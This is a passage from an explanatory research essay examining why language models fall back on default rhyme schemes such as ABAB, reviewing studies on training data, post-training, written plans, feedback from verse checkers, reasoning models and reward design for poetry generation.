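A default form could also reflect the verse that models learned from. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (Chen, Gröner and colleagues, 2024) measured the rhyme schemes in about 180,000 English quatrains by human poets. ABAB and AABB each made up roughly 25%, and less than 15% had no rhyme. ABCB came third, and its share works out to about 10%. ABBA was rarer still, so ABAB was at least 2.5 times as common as ABBA in this collection.

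These figures are approximate, because some of the "quatrains" are four consecutive lines that may cross a stanza break. They also describe collections of poetry, not the whole web.

The researchers then trained various language models on English or German quatrains, without using human preferences, and sampled 1,000 poems from each. Most models rhymed less than the human poets. Models that also learned labels for rhyme and meter came closer to the human mix of schemes, but none of them wrote much AABB, although it was common in the training data. Model size had no clear effect.

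Learning from rhymed verse is therefore not enough to make a model rhyme constantly. The chatbots in Heuser's study, by contrast, rhymed even more often than the poets in this collection, without being asked to. Still, the result doesn't rule out the training text as a cause of constant rhyming. The largest model had only 13 billion parameters, and many of the unrhymed quatrains may be failed attempts to rhyme. Among the models trained without labels, only Llama 3, the most recent, didn't produce a high share of unrhymed quatrains. A stronger model might match the poets' mix of rhymed and unrhymed quatrains more closely.

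Similar output from different companies' models can't settle the question either. Even if every chatbot wrote ABAB, the cause could be shared web text or similar post-training. The extent of the similarity is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this and reports one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. It also found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas counted as similar under the first paper's threshold, partly because they answered the same prompt, a problem that counting rhyme schemes would avoid.

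### Planning toward an instruction or a template

Post-training may also affect how early a model commits to what it will write. Li, Shi and colleagues compared base models with preference-trained versions, such as Llama 2 Chat. They collected 100 responses from each model to each of 80 short prompts, using sampling settings that made the overall variety of phrases similar across models.

The preference-trained models still repeated themselves more from one response to the next. On average, the most common run of ten words appeared in 60% of the responses to a prompt. The researchers lined up the responses and found long passages that recurred in the same order, with different text in between. They call these passages anchor spans and suggest that the spans serve as an implicit blueprint.

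Their explanation is that a model can't plan well if its own next words are unpredictable, and that returning to familiar passages makes the upcoming text easier to control. On its own text, a preference-trained model gave its most likely next token a probability of nearly 90% on average, compared with less than 70% for a base model. Probes could also predict the next few tokens better from the preference-trained model's internal state than from the base model's.

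Like other probe results, this result is consistent with planning but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't change the internal states to test the effect. The probes also looked only a few tokens ahead, and the prompts with recurring passages mostly asked for explanations instead of poems.

Even if anchor spans are plans, they could be plans for following the instruction or for filling in a template. The difference matters for verse because a template can bring its own rhyme scheme. In the coffee poems that West and Potts printed, all five by one tuned version contain "lifting fog". Three of them begin with "Rich aroma fills the air" and end the second line with "care" or "compare". A model that follows this pattern rhymes lines 1 and 2, which rules out both ABAB and ABBA.

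No prompt specified a different scheme, so these poems didn't violate any instruction. A researcher could ask the same model for a coffee poem in ABBA. If line 2 still ended in "care", the model would be following the template instead of the instruction. If "care" moved to line 4, the model would be adapting the template to the requested scheme. Repeating the test with ABAB and ABCB would show whether the model adapts reliably or just happens to get one scheme right.

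### How to separate the two causes

Post-training could also amplify a preference that the training text created. When West and Potts asked models for a random number from 0 to 10, the base models chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and the tuned versions chose it far more often.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, didn't undo the change from tuning. The tuned models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model, even when their overall randomness was at least as high. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's preferences by applying a single exponent to its probabilities, a higher temperature should have reversed it. So tuning seems to do more than that, at least for numbers.

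The same comparison for verse would require a model with public versions from each stage, such as Tülu 3. A researcher would use one prompt that even the base model can continue, such as a title followed by "a poem in four lines", and count the rhyme schemes at every stage. The three explanations predict different results:

| Source of the default | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
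| Training text | Already writes the default form about as often as the tuned model | Little change |
| Post-training | Has no clear favorite, or favors another form | A new favorite appears |
| Training text, amplified by post-training | Slightly favors one form | Favors the same form much more |

The last row best fits the poems from the Llama 3.1 version that wrote mostly AABB, since AABB was also the only complete scheme the base model used. But the base model used it in only two of ten poems, too few to show that it tends toward any one scheme.

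Adding prompts that request ABAB, ABBA, ABCB and no rhyme would show how much each training stage strengthens the effect of the instruction. Excluding failed rhymes when comparing ABAB with ABBA would keep researchers from mistaking a gain in rhyming ability for a change in habit.

Changing the post-training data would be a stronger test. The researcher could train two copies of a base model on the same requests for "a poem", answered with ABAB quatrains for one copy and ABBA quatrains for the other. If each copy adopted the form in its examples, that would show that post-training can set the default. To test raters' influence, the researcher could train two copies of one instruction-tuned model on different sets of preference pairs. In one set, the preferred poems would usually be ABAB. In the other, ABAB and ABBA would be preferred equally often.

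An older base model would make the results clearer, because its training text would contain less chatbot verse.

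## Written plans, drafts and checks

A model can also plan in its own text. It can name the rhyme scheme and list the end words before drafting the lines, then check and revise them. Reasoning models sometimes do part of this without being told to. *POEMetric*, by Li and colleagues, includes a sample in which DeepSeek-R1 breaks down the request, plans the poem stanza by stanza and tries out meters and rhymes before it starts writing the poem.

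A written plan should make the model less likely to fall back on the default form, because the model no longer has to keep the scheme in its internal state while it writes. The plan becomes part of the text the model continues, so that text includes a target for each line.

### An ABBA stanza with its endings listed first

Suppose the first two lines again end in "night" and "stone". The model starts with a list:

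1. A: night
2. B: stone
3. B: alone
4. A: white

Habit can still interfere at the third entry, where ABAB would call for "white". But the letter B comes right before the gap, and the only other word marked B is on the line above. The habit should also be weaker here because the model learned it mainly from stanzas, which look different from a labeled list.

Next, the model writes the lines. Line 3 has to end in "alone", which is the same task in any rhyme scheme. The model might write "And I was walking home alone" and then "The fields below were hard and white". To check the draft, it only has to compare the last word of each line with the list, which requires no knowledge of sound.

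Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could help. Suppose a model favors ABAB over ABBA by 9 to 1, and the letters "ABBA" multiply the odds of ABBA by 4, so it writes ABBA 31% of the time. In a list, the habit might be only 2 to 1 and the letters might multiply the odds by 20, so the model gets the order right 91% of the time. If the entry "alone" then multiplies the odds of the right rhyme by 200 when the model writes line 3, the model overcomes the 9 to 1 habit 96% of the time. Both steps go right 87% of the time.

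Listing the end words first helps much less when the model misjudges which words rhyme. If it lists "gone" as a rhyme for "stone", it will write a line that ends in "gone". So a list should fix many poems that would otherwise come out ABAB instead of ABBA, but leave most missed rhymes uncorrected. Researchers can use this difference as another way to tell habit from inability.

### Listing the words or reciting the rules

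In March 2023, AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2023) described on social media how GPT-4 kept rhyming after he told it not to. Asking it to show its work only produced "bizarre justifications". He eventually got an unrhymed poem by asking for a list of words that don't rhyme, then for a poem with each of those words at the end of a line. The same method failed with GPT-3.5. Ladish gives no counts and doesn't say whether GPT-3.5 listed the wrong words or failed to end its lines with them.

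Dimmendaal's test also supports the method. GPT-4 followed the ABBA rhyme scheme far more reliably when it had to choose each line's end word before writing the line.

Writing more before the poem isn't enough by itself. In *PoeTone*, Qu, Yuan and Färber (2025) tested 18 models on *songci*, or *ci*, a kind of Chinese lyric whose named patterns fix the number of lines, the number of characters in each line, the tones and the rhymes. One of their five prompts told the model to state the pattern's rules before writing the poem. A program then scored the poem's structure, tones and rhymes.

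Compared with a plain request, having the model state the rules first lowered the score in seven of the 18 models, including GPT-4o (from 78.6% to 71.1%), and raised it in ten, mostly by a few points. Giving the model one sample poem instead worked better in all 18. Qu and colleagues found that the models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, and suggest that the extra text diluted the constraints.

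Another possible reason is that a recited rule is still general. If the model has written only "Lines 2 and 3 rhyme", it still has to find a rhyming word when it reaches the end of line 3. It wouldn't have to if its plan already gave the word, such as "alone".

### Feedback on a draft

A model can also write a poem first and correct its form afterward, if it gets feedback on its errors. In *Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) followed up their Llama 2 study with two newer small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked for poems of 4, 7, 8 or 14 lines, or for four-line poems with 8, 10 or 13 syllables per line. An evaluator counted the lines or syllables and reported any errors, and the model tried again, up to ten rounds in all. The evaluator was either one of the two models or Erato, a rule-based program for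 analyzing verse. The study covered 3,234 sessions.

One default weakened quickly, as the line counts show. Llama 2's larger version had usually failed at seven lines, but neither Gemma 2 nor Llama 3.1 ever needed feedback on a seven-line poem. Gemma 2 still had trouble with longer poems, especially those with an odd number of lines. It failed 36% of requests for 13 lines, 79% for 15 and all requests for 17. Llama 3.1 failed at most 10% of requests at those lengths.

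Syllables were much harder, and nearly every first draft needed correction. Feedback brought the counts closer to the target whichever evaluator supplied it, but Erato helped more than the language models did overall:

| Evaluator | Syllable-counting accuracy in a pilot test | Average rounds, Llama 3.1 writing | Average rounds, Gemma 2 writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erato | 76% | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 62% | 8.6 | 8.4 |
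| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 8.6 | 9.4 |

The feedback was worded the same way in every case, so Erato's advantage presumably came from better counting. In 76% of sessions with Erato, Llama 3.1's final text had the right number of syllables in every line. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Erato also did the final scoring and makes mistakes. In one session that the paper presents as a success, the evaluator accepted the 11-syllable line "Leather-bound and sturdy frame structure strongly" as having 13.

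The same line shows how Llama 3.1 often fixed its syllable counts, by adding words at the end. In a poem about a router, it changed "flowing fast and free" to "flowing free now", which broke the rhyme with "me". The share of Llama's lines that rhymed fell from 70% in the first draft to 18% in the last. Gemma 2 rewrote whole pairs of lines and kept its rhymes (88% before, 89% after), but its syllable counts improved less than Llama's.

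The prompts didn't require rhyme, so Llama 3.1 didn't break any instruction by dropping it. But a model asked for ABBA in iambic tetrameter would need feedback on both rhyme and meter, or a list of fixed end words that forced it to add syllables earlier in the line.

Feedback can also help models fix rhymes. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, the study of Modern Greek, a program checked each poem's rhymes and described any errors to the model, which had up to 15 tries. Over 26 requests, Claude 3.7 produced 19 valid poems with this feedback, up from one without it. GPT-4o rose from none to 11 and Claude 4.5 from none to nine.

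Some of that gain could be luck, since the study had no condition in which models tried again without comments. A model that succeeded once in every 26 tries, on average, would have a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries. Claude 3.7 reached 73%, so the comments probably helped, though the 44% estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single success.

When asked for rhymes stressed on the third syllable from the end, models often wrote rhymes stressed on the second from the end, an error that resembles a return to a default form. When the program pointed this out to GPT-4o, the model produced a valid rhyme of the requested kind on the next try, so it could write one even though the original request had not been enough.

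Feedback also has limits. The seven months of prompting described in *Creating a digital poet* never produced consistent rhyme in Hebrew, and requests that combined several unusual features failed even with the Greek program's comments.

### Can a model be its own checker?

A model that plans without outside help has to judge rhymes itself, and this matters most when it chooses the end words. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. In the Greek study, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying rhyme types from 8% to 50% but lowered Claude 4.5's from 54% to 46%. In classical Chinese, where many old rhymes no longer sound alike, *Neo-Classic* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model it tested, scored 59% on rhyme validation, compared with 86% for human experts. English is probably easier for these models, but neither result suggests that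 they can always catch their own bad rhymes.

Software for writers often uses a program, rather than the language model, to check meter and rhyme. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool for adapting song lyrics, has Gemini 3 Flash write 15 candidates for one line at a time, then uses fixed rules to check each candidate's syllables, accents and rhymes. The model has to meet the requirements of only a single line, and the tool doesn't rely on it to judge the sound.

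### Reasoning models

Reasoning models should benefit from written plans, drafts and checks, and o1 did well on rare versions of simple tasks. But reasoning models were not reliably better than other models in *POEMetric*, whose overall ranking combines form with quality.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CCiV*, scored form separately. They asked 17 models for *ci* poems in 30 patterns, first giving only the pattern's name and then spelling out the length and tones of every line. A poem passed the structure test only if it had the right number of lines and every line had exactly the right number of characters. These are some of the results:

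| Model | Reasoning model | Correct structure, name only | Correct structure, pattern spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | No | 39% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 62% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 57% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | No | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 43% | 49% |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek-R1 did well but not best, and QwQ 32B did worse than an ordinary Qwen model less than half its size. So mixing form with quality can't fully explain the weak results of reasoning models in *POEMetric*. But neither study compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and the structure score leaves out rhyme.

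Many patterns have several historical variants. In the experiment, models given only a pattern's name often wrote a popular variant instead of the standard one. Zhao and colleagues think this reflects how often each variant appears in the training data. Spelling out the standard pattern doubled Qwen-max's score, but small models tended to do worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the long template.

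*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation, based on other kinds of writing, for why reasoning doesn't help more. Across three pairs of models, reasoning raised scores on two writing benchmarks by about 1% or less, while it at least doubled or nearly doubled scores on a hard mathematics test. When the models wrote, their reasoning mostly set goals and rarely included the checking and backtracking that had helped in mathematics. If the same is true of verse, a reasoning model may name an ABBA scheme and sketch the images for each stanza, but never check its line endings against the scheme.

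Those habits can change with training. Liu and colleagues taught Qwen3 8B to find and fix problems in its drafts, and its score on one writing benchmark rose from 71.8 to 83.8. The same model scored 80.2 after training on another model's outputs followed by reinforcement learning, so learning to revise probably accounts for only part of the gain. Language models judged the writing, and the benchmark doesn't test rhyme schemes.

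Reasoning can even make models worse at simple operations on text. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 90% on the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026) without its reasoning mode and 82% with it.

### Training with a checker as the reward

A program that checks verse can also supply the reward in training. *LyriCAR* (2025) does this for song translation: Qwen3 8B writes several versions of a passage, four automatic measures score them, and training shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. One measure, for rhyme, averages how well each line's ending matches the next line's.

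That measure would be a poor teacher of rhyme schemes. If a perfect rhyme counts as 1 and no rhyme as 0, quatrains would earn these rewards:

| Scheme | Neighboring lines that rhyme | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| AABB | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| ABBA | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| ABAB | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |

The reward does not depend on the scheme requested in the prompt. Under the preference-training formula with β = 0.1, a reward gap of one-third would multiply the odds of AABB over ABBA by about 28. The other measures would dilute this effect, but a model trained this way on poems could develop a new default scheme. That may not matter for songs, which can keep one rhyme throughout.

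For verse, the program would have to compare each poem with the scheme in its own prompt and penalize extra rhymes as well as missing ones. *PoeTone* comes closer to this. Its rule checker scored several attempts at each poem against the requested pattern, and the researchers then trained three small models on the best attempts, using ordinary training rather than reinforcement learning. The models' scores for form improved by up to 5.88%. A limited search found no study that rewarded a model for matching whichever English rhyme scheme the prompt requested.

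Training can also encourage a model to restate a request as a set of constraints before writing. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason from sample poems, without a rule checker. Its notes included constraints such as "free verse" and "unrhymed, natural cadences". The study measured how often the model's poems beat expert ones in a comparison, but did not check whether they stayed unrhymed.

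### What success with a written plan implies

If a model writes ABAB when simply asked for ABBA but succeeds after listing its own end words, it must have understood what the letters meant and known at least some suitable rhymes, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its earlier failure. Matthews and Hamilton similarly found that models have far more rhymes available than they usually use.

How much a successful poem shows about a model depends on which steps the model did itself. If the user supplies the end words "night, stone, alone, white", success shows only that the model can end lines on given words. If a program corrects the rhymes, some of the knowledge of sound comes from the program. Llama 3.1 counted syllables badly but reached its syllable targets using Erato's counts.

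Success also doesn't show that the model plans the form internally. If "alone" is already on the list, the model can copy it near the end of the line without having prepared a rhyme at the line break. Success doesn't show why the plain request failed either, because a written list could help whether the model had planned the wrong rhyme, lost the right one or not planned at all.

The list might not guide the poem. A researcher could test this by stopping the model after it lists its end words, swapping "alone" and "white", and letting it continue. If line 3 then ends in "white", the list controls the rhyme. If it still ends in "alone", the model is following the original instruction or a separate plan.
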